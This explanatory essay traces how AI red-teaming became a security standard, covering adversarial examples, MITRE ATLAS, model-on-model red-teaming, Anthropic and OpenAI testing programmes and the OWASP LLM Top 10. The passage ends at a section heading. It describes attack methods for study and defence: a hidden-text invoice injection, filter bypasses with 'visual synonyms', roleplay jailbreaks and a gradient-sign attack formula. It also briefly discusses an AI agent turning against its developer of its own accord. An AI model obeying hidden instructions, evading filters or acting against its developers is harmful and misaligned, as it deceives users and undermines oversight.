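# How AI red-teaming and safety testing became security standards and commercial products

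## Red-teaming, application security and what institutionalisation means

AI red-teaming is structured testing in which people, or programs they have written, attack an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system to find flaws, harmful outputs or ways to misuse it. In the early 2010s such attacks appeared mostly in research papers. By 2026 companies sold software for red-teaming, some buyers asked about it before signing a contract, and legislators had begun to write rules for auditors of AI. Social scientists call this kind of change institutionalisation, in which a practice becomes an expected routine with written rules, paid roles, products and sanctions.

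The effect of institutionalisation on the testing itself is less clear. Routine can make testing more careful, because somebody has to do it every year and somebody else reviews the result, but the same requirements can also make it more superficial. Testers may also come to depend on the people whose systems they test. Judging these effects requires some knowledge of what terms such as "red-teaming" meant in the fields that first used them.

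### Two uses of one word

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for its opponent. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the Pentagon set up formal red team units, and a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question their own side's assumptions, so military red-teaming covered both playing the enemy and arguing against one's own side's plans.

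Network security mainly adopted red-teaming's practice of imitating an enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators imitate attackers against classified systems. A cyber red team today pursues a goal that a real adversary might have, such as copying a payroll database, and may combine network intrusion with an office break-in or a phone call that tricks an employee. The defenders often do not know that the exercise is under way, so it also shows whether anyone notices and how they respond. The client and the team agree beforehand on rules of engagement, which set out what the team may touch. If the team finds a flaw in another company's product, it customarily follows coordinated disclosure, telling the maker privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing.

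AI developers use "red-teaming" for almost any adversarial test. A 2023 US executive order described AI red-teaming as structured testing for flaws, often in a controlled setting and together with the AI's developer. In *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, a toolmaker at the testing company Giskard writes that this is closer to what security specialists call a penetration test, and that much of what is called red-teaming consists of running a stock set of prompts and writing up the replies. The writer thinks everybody should do at least that as a first step, and doesn't object to AI developers borrowing the term, since security specialists had themselves borrowed it from the army.

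Publications on AI red-teaming and cyber red-teaming show how different the two trades are. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about cyber red-teaming. Every one of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported the stages that come before an attack in network security, such as agreeing the terms of the engagement, scanning the target and analysing its weak points. Papers are an imperfect guide to what hired teams do, since much commercial work is never published, but publishing habits alone probably don't explain so complete a split.

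Sinha and colleagues conclude that the two fields should merge, because an attacker takes the easiest way in, whether through the model or the ordinary software around it. They also report the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software, so it needs its own disclosure centres and bug-bounty programmes (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), and that applying cybersecurity practices to it would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change. Their reply that attackers ignore the boundary is convincing for attacks, but less so for harms that AI systems cause without an attacker.

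### How application security works

Application security, or AppSec, is the practice of finding and fixing weaknesses in software applications. It relies on a few instruments that all predate the current AI boom, and one weakness, database injection, shows how they fit together. An attacker types a database command into a form field, and a poorly written application runs it as one of its own.

A ranked risk list brings the weakness to developers' attention. The best-known lists come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose volunteers group flaws by type, rank the types, and add examples and advice. Programmers who never read research papers may well read ten short entries. A scanner then looks for the weakness automatically, for example by entering a stray quotation mark in every field of a website and watching for a database error. It is cheap and can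 run every night, but it finds only what its makers thought to include.

In a penetration test, the client hires people to break into its systems within an agreed scope, usually with the defenders' knowledge. A good tester combines small faults, for example by using a weak password on a forgotten test server to reach a backup of the customer database. The results depend heavily on who does the test and how long they spend on it.

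In a compliance audit, the auditor compares the organisation with a written standard and asks for evidence that the required controls exist, such as a policy, a recent scan report, or a ticket showing that an engineer fixed a fault. The audit doesn't normally involve attacking anything. Scanner makers use the list to decide what their products check for, and the scan reports become evidence for the auditor. This arrangement suited database injection well because programmers know how to prevent it. They can send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text never runs.

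### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and guardrails

Nobody has an equivalent fix for applications built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any uploaded documents all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell commands from content. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with input, typed by a user or hidden in material the model reads, that makes an AI application act against its developer's intentions. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce output its training or rules forbid.

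People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and one piece of text can be both, but either can occur without the other. A user who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent has jailbroken it. A shopkeeper who hides a sentence in a web page so that a shopping assistant recommends his shop has carried out a prompt injection, even though the recommendation breaks no content rule.

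Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues point out. They compare the situation with Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and with the Border Gateway Protocol, the insecure but irreplaceable method by which networks route internet traffic. In those cases industry blocks known attacks, makes new ones harder to carry out and layers several defences. A guardrail is a defence of this sort for AI, a filter, usually itself a model, that screens another model's inputs or outputs. It tries to catch text that would exploit a weakness but does not remove the weakness.

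### Security and safety

Security concerns whether an attacker can read data they should not see, alter it, or bring the service down, while safety concerns whether the system does harm, with or without an attacker. If a stranger gets a hospital's chatbot to reveal patient records, the hospital has a security problem. If the chatbot answers a parent's honest question with the wrong dose of a medicine, the hospital has a safety problem, and the chatbot could still pass every injection test.

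The two overlap in misuse. A user who jailbreaks a model to get help with a weapon is an attacker in the security sense, but the victims are third parties unconnected to the company that runs the model. Sinha and colleagues note that cyber red teams have mainly dealt with harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation. For the wider harms of AI, they advise bringing in psychologists, chemists or virologists as needed. The case least familiar to security people is an AI agent that acts against its developer's intentions of its own accord, because the software itself is the attacker. The closest parallel Sinha and colleagues find is the insider threat, an employee who turns against the firm.

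### One finding on its way to an audit

Suppose an insurer runs a chatbot for its claims clerks, who upload repair invoices and ask whether the claims look sound. With the insurer's permission, a researcher adds a line of white text to one invoice's white background, where the model can read it but the clerk cannot see it. The line tells the chatbot to report that a colleague has already verified the claim, and in 12 of 20 tries it does. The insurer and the numbers are invented, but such a finding now goes through an ordinary process.

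First the researcher writes a paper. She includes the hidden line, the model's name and version, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts judged to have succeeded. She also reports that the attack mostly failed on invoices longer than ten pages. Because reviewers want a general result, she leaves out most of the detail about the insurer, including the question of whether a supervisor would have caught the false verification before anyone paid out.

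The volunteers who edit a risk list read her paper along with thirty others. Under "prompt injection", they describe a document with hidden instructions, suggest precautions and rank the entry. They include the type of weakness and leave out the 12 in 20, the model version and the ten pages, because the entry has to hold for every application. But the entry gives the weakness a name that a developer can use when asking her manager for time to deal with it.

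An engineer at a scanner company needs a test that a machine can mark. Whether a reply would mislead a clerk is a matter of judgement, so he changes the hidden line to tell the chatbot to answer with a nonsense word. The application fails if the word appears. He generates two hundred variants, so the finding has a number again and anyone can repeat the measurement next week. But the number measures how often the chatbot gives the nonsense word, not how often it would mislead a clerk. A chatbot may ignore the instruction to say the word and still accept a plausible sentence about a colleague. And unless its makers have built it to adapt, the scanner does not work out why an attempt failed and try another way, as a person would.

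Next a vendor trains a guardrail on many such texts and places it between the upload button and the model. The guardrail is built around what attacks tend to look like and ignores what this particular chatbot does for its clerks, which was central to the original finding. The hidden line would have gained the attacker nothing if the insurer had taken verification status only from its own records. The guardrail may also stop an honest invoice that says "please disregard our previous bill". But it blocks some real attacks in daily use, which neither the paper nor the list could do.

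Finally, the finding becomes an audit item requiring the organisation to test its AI applications for prompt injection and maintain controls against it. The auditor asks for a scan report from the past twelve months and a screenshot showing that the guardrail is on. She now has a date, a responsible person and a document that a customer or a court could demand. The invoice no longer appears in the record, and the scan result may not either. Under many standards, the insurer could pass with a poor score if it had also filed a plan to improve it.

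These losses matter less if an engineer can trace the audit item back to the scan, and the scan back to the paper. The engineer can then recover the detail about long invoices and test whether it still holds. If those links break, the audit item may stay unchanged even when a new attack works on long invoices as well.

### Two ideas from sociology

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (first published in 1983), DiMaggio and Powell (2000) offer a general explanation of why thousands of organisations might take up the same tests, even without much evidence for them. They argue that the pressure on organisations to become more bureaucratic now comes from the state and the professions rather than from market competition. Once organisations form a recognisable field, "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them".

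In their account, this similarity has three sources. The first is coercion by bodies an organisation depends on, such as governments and large customers. The second is imitation, as managers copy whoever appears to be doing well when goals are vague or the technology is poorly understood. The third is professional norms, which spread through staff who have the same training and belong to the same associations. All three can operate without any evidence that the practice makes an organisation work better.

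If coercion shapes AI testing, tests should spread according to contracts and laws more than danger. A start-up that sells chatbots to banks would run whatever test the banks name in their questionnaires. Imitation should also be strong, because nobody can say how much red-teaming is enough. Smaller firms would copy the published practices of famous laboratories, even where those practices suit only a laboratory. If the testers trained in network security, their norms would make AI testing resemble it. Safety problems that have no attacker could then get less attention, because the practices carried over from network security have no obvious place for them.

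Similarity alone, however, reveals little about why firms adopted a practice. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, a review of this research, observes that many empirical studies treated similarity as a cause of a practice's spread, whereas the original theory treated it as a possible outcome. A hundred firms may run the same scan because a regulator pressured them or because the scan finds problems. It helps to know whether they adopted it before or after anyone had shown that it finds problems. The review also covers decoupling, in which organisations separate their formal structure from their actual work. At the insurer, that would mean having a red-teaming policy that the chatbot team has never read.

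In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power (1999), an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argues that people demand more of audits than audits can deliver. He also argues that audits bring their own values into the organisations that undergo them, often causing unintended harm. Because auditors cannot inspect everything, they examine an organisation's own controls, and the organisation learns to produce work that leaves a record. The subtitle refers to the risk that checking continues with little connection to what it is meant to check.

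Applied to AI, the argument implies that testing will drift towards whatever is easy to document. A dated scan with a score is better audit evidence than three weeks of open-ended attack that produce one strange result nobody can explain, even if that result matters more. The argument also implies that customers will be falsely reassured, because they will take a certificate to be about the chatbot when it is mainly about the insurer's paperwork.

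Power's later work is less gloomy. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) explains the growth of auditing through the audit trail, the chain of records that auditing both needs and generates. It argues that auditing does not inherently destroy value and may add to it. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) presents that model as his answer to critics of the book. The insurer could also illustrate this more favourable view, if nobody there would have run a scan without the audit item.

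A certificate is not enough to distinguish a useful audit from a ritual one, because both can end in the same certificate. Better signs are whether engineers change the chatbot after a bad scan, whether the tests change when attackers change their methods, and whether the auditor has ever failed a paying client.

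## 2013–2022: from adversarial examples to red teams inside AI companies

Modern research on attacking AI systems took off with image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "car" or "ostrich". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a change too small for a person to see could change the category, contrary to what most researchers expected.

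### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network choose a specific wrong category. An exact search was too hard, so they used an approximate one that succeeded on every picture they tried. In one demonstration, the altered pictures looked the same as the originals, but the network labeled them all "ostrich". The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples.

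Random noise reduces a network's accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. When the team added enough noise to handwritten digits to make them barely readable, a network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Examples made for one digit classifier also fooled a smaller, separately trained one 20.3% of the time, while a larger amount of random noise caused no errors. This matters for security because an attacker who cannot see inside a company's model may be able to build a substitute and develop attacks on it.

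Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the way many tiny changes add up. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most a tiny amount, ε, can raise the pixels that have positive weights and lower those that have negative ones, so that every change pushes the total in the same direction. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the total moves by ε × m × n. If ε is 0.007, m is 0.01 and the picture has 100,000 pixels, the total moves by 7, even though the change to each pixel is too small to see. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave in much the same way, partly because designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train.

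This explanation led to a much faster attack. A network's cost function, J, measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker calculates whether J would rise or fall as each pixel of the picture x gets brighter, and then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the answer worse:

altered picture = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The method replaces the long search with one calculation. In the best-known illustration, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, it makes a network classify a photograph of a panda as a "gibbon". On handwritten digits, with a larger ε, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

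Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on both ordinary and altered digits, and its error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9%. The result has not held up well, because they measured it with the same attack they had used in training, and later researchers devised stronger ones. *Adversarial Examples* describes some that repeat the attack's step many times and others that add a random element to get past networks trained this way. The underlying discovery still stands, and more than a decade after it, Sinha and colleagues judged that researchers had made little progress on making image classifiers robust.

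The subject nevertheless stayed academic for years, probably because the papers were about how networks learn. Goodfellow's team valued adversarial training partly because it also reduced errors on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. The attacker in these experiments controlled every pixel and usually knew the network's weights, and a misclassified digit cost nobody money. A company deciding what to protect would have found little in the papers about who might attack it this way, or why.

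Each picture in the experiments had a correct label, which the network either gave or didn't, so two laboratories could agree on whether an attack had worked. Later red-teamers have struggled to define success as clearly.

### What companies lacked in 2020

By 2020 Google, Microsoft and IBM had announced plans to secure their machine-learning systems. To find out how other organisations were doing, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all from Microsoft, interviewed 28 of them for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Twenty-two worked in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare, finance, government and cybersecurity, and the others in fields such as farming and publishing.

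Of the 28 organisations, 22 said they did not have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and were looking for guidance. Three government bodies gave no usable answer. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which Microsoft later repeated in its publicity, and which is almost the same proportion as 22 of the 25 usable answers. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six, all of them large or governmental, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that his organisation worried most about fraudulent emails and malicious software, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

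When asked which attack would do the most harm, ten organisations chose data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material that a model learns from, and two chose adversarial examples. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that the answers were influenced by Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to send abusive messages. If they are right, that incident influenced companies more than six years of research on adversarial images.

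These answers suggest a demand for guidance and ready-made tools, and much less willingness to hire specialists. Many security analysts also assumed that programming libraries from companies like Google and Facebook had already been tested against such attacks, and one organisation that rented machine learning as an online service expected its supplier to make it robust. Such buyers would want a product that ordinary staff could run without understanding the research, and vendors later sold them roughly that.

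Microsoft's interview sample was small, left out start-ups, and came mostly from the United States and Europe. Microsoft also sold machine-learning services and security products, so it had reasons to find organisations unprepared. But the sample leaned towards organisations that take security seriously, and a broader one would probably have shown even less preparation. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), which took the Microsoft interviews as a model, cites a similar finding by Boenisch and colleagues, who questioned 72 people and concluded that practitioners knew little about threats to machine-learning systems because getting the system to work came first. Guidance is no longer scarce, since OWASP published its first list of risks for language-model applications in 2023 and Microsoft has released testing tools.

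Siva Kumar and colleagues modeled their remedy on security practices for ordinary software. After the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web servers in 2001, the company stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with programmers to fix known faults. This work led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a routine that became common across the industry. By Microsoft's count, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista. Siva Kumar's team compared each step of the routine with practice in machine learning and found no shared catalogue of attacks, no agreed way to number and score flaws, and no established method for repairing a model after an attack.

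They also recommended red-teaming, which they defined as an independent security team exploiting a system by any means possible. Facebook was the only company they knew to have started an AI red team. Many people who later used the term dropped the requirement that the team be independent.

### A catalogue in a familiar layout

Eight months after the interviews appeared, Microsoft helped to supply the missing catalogue. On 22 October 2020 it released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and eleven other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus and two universities. Microsoft's announcement, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), cited the interviews and a rise in attacks that the company had seen over four years. It also quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner that,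 through 2022, 30% of cyberattacks on AI would use poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial samples. The forecast did not estimate how many attacks there would be.

The matrix copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's goal at that stage, such as getting in or copying data out. The techniques listed under it are ways to achieve that goal. An ATT&CK entry contains a description of the technique, the groups known to use it, suggestions for detecting it and references for further reading. A case study traces one attack from column to column.

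Suppose a thief wants a copy of a bank's fraud detector. He reads what the bank's engineers have published about it, opens an ordinary account, and sends in thousands of small transactions, recording which ones the detector blocks until he has enough examples to train an imitation. In the matrix, each of these steps would belong to a different tactic, and each gives the bank a different chance to notice him. An adversarial-example paper would normally cover only the mathematics of the final step, while the matrix places that step in a sequence that a security analyst can watch for.

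The project chose its layout to suit security analysts. Siva Kumar and colleagues had already asked researchers to register new attacks in ATT&CK, MITRE's existing framework, so that analysts could see all kinds of attack in one place. *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, the project's own documentation, likewise explains that security analysts were the main audience. Many of them already knew ATT&CK well. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, a survey that month by the University of California, Berkeley, and the security company McAfee found that more than 80% of companies used it. PortSwigger's *Framework aimed at helping security pros detect and remediate threats* quotes Microsoft's hope that analysts would be able to "orient themselves" among the new threats. The catalogue reflects what DiMaggio and Powell call professional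 norms, since people trained in network security wrote it for colleagues with the same training.

The borrowing added some rigour. Microsoft and MITRE started the catalogue with attacks they had checked against machine-learning systems in actual use, a stricter requirement than fooling a digit classifier in a laboratory. However, the entries do not include how often an attack succeeds or how common it is, and there is seldom a patch to list. Like the earlier interviews, the catalogue also leaves out harm that happens without an attacker.

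In 2021 more organisations joined, and the partners issued a second version under the name MITRE ATLAS, as Law records in a University of South Australia glossary. ATLAS has replaced the matrix but keeps the ATT&CK layout.

### One model attacks another

Anyone can attack a chatbot by typing, and the failure is often an offensive or dangerous sentence, which people have to judge. Before 2022, developers mostly looked for such failures by paying people to write provocative questions. Perez, Huang and colleagues, a team mainly at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had a language model write the questions instead in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022).

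In Perez and colleagues' method, a "red" model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier flags the harmful answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Gopher also served as the red model. The researchers gave it the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, let it continue, and collected 500,000 questions. The classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

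They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the red model for each offensive reply it provoked. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible was very effective. The higher success rate therefore came largely from one trick, and the earlier run, with its much lower rate, showed a wider range of what could go wrong.

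The same method also found problems other than rudeness. In 1,709 replies the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. In another test it gave out real telephone numbers, including a suicide hotline's, sometimes in the wrong context. Perez and colleagues also compared their results with an older collection of human-written attacks. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human collection. People asked offensive questions 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the model's first batch. The two methods seem to find different failures, and Perez and colleagues recommended using both.

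All of these results depend on the classifier. Perez and colleagues trained it on the human collection, so it could miss kinds of offence absent from that collection. A classifier trained to detect hate speech will also miss false medical advice. They therefore presented the method as a way to find many failures and warned against treating it as a complete check.

Perez and colleagues also argued for testing by the developer's own staff. Insiders can send as many questions as their computers allow, compare the replies with private training data, and fix the model before anyone outside uses it. Outsiders normally face usage limits and cannot tell whether a leaked sentence came from a confidential file. The developer can reduce this disadvantage by giving outsiders more access, and Perez and colleagues suggested lifting the usage limits for outside teams that are there to help. More capable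 models have replaced Gopher, but automated scanners still use the three-step design.

### Crowd workers attack Anthropic's models

Later in 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described an effort at the AI company Anthropic that used human attackers. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowd workers, nearly all recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. In each conversation, the worker tried to make an AI assistant behave badly. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

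The workers' choices had a second use. Anthropic trained a separate model on them to give any reply a harmlessness score, and then used that model to build safer assistants. The team compared four kinds of assistant, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters):

- a plain language model, with a single example to make it hold a conversation
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation placed before the user's text
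- a version that wrote 16 replies each time and showed only the two with the best harmlessness scores
- a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model itself so that its replies earn better scores.

The best-known finding is that the RLHF assistants became harder to attack as they grew, whereas the other kinds showed no clear trend. But this pattern appears only in the harmlessness scores. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any kind of assistant. Anthropic had also trained the RLHF assistants to raise the same score it then used to measure them, which Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge makes good results on it likely. The larger assistants may have been safer, or they may only have become better at getting high scores. The result is also weak evidence about today's models, because it comes from 2022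 models that are tiny by current standards.

Some of the other findings have held up better. The 14 examples of good conversation had worked well in Anthropic's earlier tests, which used a fixed set of prompts, but they made little difference against people who could change their approach from one message to the next. The version that chose among 16 replies was the hardest to attack. The team thought this was largely because it avoided answering, which makes an assistant less useful but improves its score on a test that counts only harmful replies.

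Ganguli and colleagues also checked whether people agree on what counts as a successful attack. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated them on the scale the original attackers had used. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement, and rose only to 0.49 when the scale was reduced to yes or no. The team described this as "poor to fair" agreement. Identifying a digit classifier's mistakes doesn't require such ratings, so testers lost a good deal of precision when they moved from pictures to conversation.

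The choice of attackers mattered too. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and a few of them reused a template because they earned more by finishing sooner. Nobody tried to get the assistant to write malicious code, although it had been trained partly on computer code. Anthropic's staff succeeded with a kind of attack the workers had missed, asking the assistant to play a malevolent character. When an assistant explained how to make a bomb, neither the workers nor the researchers could be sure the instructions would work. Ganguli and colleagues proposed bringing in outside organisations with the relevant expertise.

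They published the data and a list of questions they could not settle on their own, including who should do red-teaming and what counts as success. They observed that most organisations that red-team their systems have strong reasons to keep the results private. An AI company that publishes its failures gives its critics material and may also help attackers.

### OpenAI's outside testers

By then, OpenAI had begun to use the kind of specialist that Anthropic's experiment lacked. It has hired or invited outside testers for its most advanced models since DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the programme works. This is OpenAI's own account, so it is better evidence of the company's procedures than of their success.

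OpenAI's staff decide which risks matter most for a new model, using early test results and a threat model, which sets out who might cause what harm and to whom. They then look for testers suited to those risks. For GPT-4, a language model, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model would act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, they were misleading pictures and bias. Testers may be individual experts, academic groups or firms that sell red-teaming. The company also considers testers' age, gender, education, languages and where they live. Testers can expand or change the list of risks once they start.

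The version of the model that they receive limits what they can find, as the stages that Ahmad and colleagues distinguish make clear:

| What testers receive | What they can examine | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| An early model without safety measures | Its basic abilities and risks | How the finished product behaves, and some abilities, because the model is harder to use |
| An early model with some safety measures | Whether it refuses harmful requests | The safeguards that OpenAI adds later |
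| A pre-release model with safeguards in and around it | Whether filters and other protections hold | Live monitoring and the enforcement of rules against users |
| The released product | Everything that an ordinary user meets | The chance to fix faults before the public finds them |

Some testers get programmatic access and can send many requests, while others use the ordinary product or an interface that shows several replies side by side. OpenAI usually asks for findings in a set format that includes the prompt, the reply, the type of problem and its estimated severity.

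With DALL-E 2, testers got past a filter for sexual images by using what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, and OpenAI strengthened its protections before launch. With DALL-E 3, the company had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote them. This gave OpenAI an automated test that it could repeat with little effort on later versions. The method combines human discovery with the kind of automation that Perez and colleagues had tried, but it turns an open-ended search into a fixed test, which will gradually become outdated as attackers change their methods.

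Ahmad and colleagues say that independent experts increase trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Outside testers bring knowledge that OpenAI lacks, and they have less reason than its employees to want a launch to go ahead on time. But OpenAI selects them, decides which version they see, and chooses how much of their work to describe in the system cards it publishes with its models. Testers also benefit from being chosen, because early access can give them an advantage in their own research or business. OpenAI lists this among the programme's risks but does not say how it deals with testers who might keep quiet to be invited back. Ahmad and colleagues concede that somebody outside the company should set the thresholds for acceptable risk, and that there should be a way to hold developers to account for what testers find.

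## 2023: the first OWASP list, a public contest and a US executive order

Until 2023, the companies that made the most capable language models largely decided for themselves what red teams should look for, and they seldom had to disclose the results. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, millions of people began using these models, and many firms wanted to build them into their products. Within a year, security volunteers had written a list of risks for those firms, visitors to a hacker convention had attacked models from eight suppliers, and the US government had ordered some developers to report what their red teams found.

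### A weekend draft

Steve Wilson, who started the list, was chief product officer at Contrast Security, which sells application-security tools. He had spent most of his career in software development and had a low opinion of careless scanning. In *OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, an episode of The Application Security Podcast recorded in 2023, he recalled that a previous employer's security team had bought new tools after some embarrassing incidents, scanned the company's source code and filed a thousand tickets in one day. The engineers put their own plans aside for about three months, although almost none of the tickets described a real problem.

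Wilson began reading about the security of large language models (LLMs) in spring 2023. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his later O'Reilly book, he says he had ChatGPT summarise the papers he found, showed it examples from OWASP's list of web risks, and asked it to write a list for LLMs in the same format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, Contrast's chief technology officer, who had written the first OWASP Top 10 in 2001, without mentioning that ChatGPT had produced most of it. Williams told him to propose it to OWASP, which approved the project in May.

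The format strongly shaped the content of the draft, which ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* reproduces. Half of its ten entries were ordinary web application faults, such as weak access controls and error messages that reveal too much. The others included prompt injection, data leakage and "inadequate AI alignment", a mismatch between a model's objectives and behaviour and its intended use.

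### Nearly 500 volunteers and a vote

Wilson expected perhaps 15 people to be interested. After he announced the project on LinkedIn, 260 signed up within a couple of weeks, and 170 joined the first video call. OWASP (2023) later put the team at nearly 500 experts, with over 125 active contributors. The count of active contributors better reflects how many people did the work, since anyone could join, and Wilson told podcast listeners they were welcome even if they only wanted to watch.

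He set an eight-week timetable because companies were already rushing products to market, and a list that took a year would be out of date by the time it came out. Five weeks in, OWASP (2023) announced version 0.5, which kept half of the draft's entries and replaced the rest, including the one on alignment. Version 1.0 followed in August, and version 1.1, a light revision, on 16 October.

The volunteers spent a month proposing weaknesses and wrote up 43 of them. They cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. A small team then revised each entry, and OWASP invited public comment. OWASP's account doesn't include vote tallies, so outsiders cannot tell how narrowly the tenth entry beat the eleventh.

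John Sotiropoulos, a security architect in the core group, explained the ranking in Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. The group considered how sophisticated each weakness was and how relevant to the way people use language models. Prompt injection came first because every application faces it, whichever model it uses. Insecure plugins came seventh because many applications have no plugins, the add-ons that connect a model to other services. This reasoning about exposure is sensible, but it includes no estimate of how often attacks had occurred or what they had cost. Wilson said at the time that he expected later editions to use more data from real breaches, as other OWASP lists did.

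In a 2026 article, ReversingLabs reported him as saying that the risks had been purely theoretical when the project first made its list, which slightly understates the evidence at the time. In version 0.5, OWASP (2023) cited a breach at OpenAI that involved a faulty third-party package, and referred readers to researchers' working attacks on ChatGPT plugins. The volunteers had no count of incidents, though, and the project did not test its votes against such records until the 2026 edition.

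The lack of data did not slow the list's spread. In July 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services referred in an advisory to version 0.5, which OWASP was still calling a preview. This is the kind of imitation that DiMaggio and Powell describe.

The contributors' employers included Google, Amazon's cloud division, IBM and three universities, as well as several firms that sell security testing, among them Snyk, HackerOne and Contrast. Wilson openly told the podcast that vendors had an interest in the list because they could not easily build tools until somebody had settled which weaknesses to look for, and Contrast was already studying the question. So people who would later sell the tests helped to choose what the tests would cover, and they had good reason to favour weaknesses that a product could detect. The final list still includes at least two, excessive agency and overreliance,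 that are hard to scan for.

### The first ten

OWASP did not sort its entries by origin, but the examples and references make most of the origins fairly clear:

| Entry in version 1.1 | What goes wrong | Where the concern came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Text from a user or document overrides the developer's instructions | Security, by analogy with database injection |
| 2. Insecure output handling | The application runs or displays the model's output unchecked | Security |
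| 3. Training data poisoning | Somebody tampers with the material a model learns from | Research on attacking machine learning |
| 4. Model denial of service | Expensive requests slow the service or run up its bills | Security |
| 5. Supply chain vulnerabilities | Outside data, models or software contain faults | Security |
| 6. Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals confidential data | Security and privacy |
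| 7. Insecure plugin design | An add-on accepts whatever the model sends it | Security |
| 8. Excessive agency | The model has more power to act than it needs | A security rule applied to a safety problem |
| 9. Overreliance | People trust false or inappropriate output | Safety |
| 10. Model theft | Somebody copies a proprietary model | Research on attacking machine learning |

Excessive agency shows what the security tradition could contribute to safety. Version 0.5 describes a customer-service chatbot that can issue refunds. The developer instructs it in writing never to refund more than one month's fees, but a customer persuades it to refund a hundred years' worth. OWASP's remedy is to put the one-month limit in the payment system, where no conversation can change it. The limit would also hold if the chatbot made a mistake with no attacker involved.

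Most of OWASP's advice on prompt injection is similar. It tells developers to give the model as few permissions as possible, to ask a person to approve sensitive actions, and to keep outside documents separate from the user's request. Version 1.1 states that there is no "fool-proof prevention within the LLM". Wilson recalled in 2026 that people once thought they could largely avoid prompt injection by taking care, as with database injection. He himself was more pessimistic in 2023, when he told the podcast that it had as much in common with phishing, the fraudulent emails that companies had not ended despite training staff to spot them for 20 years. He had hoped that one of the experts who joined would have a solution, but none did. The idea he found most promising was a small, separate model that would only screen incoming text, which is essentially a guardrail.

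### Safety concerns without an entry

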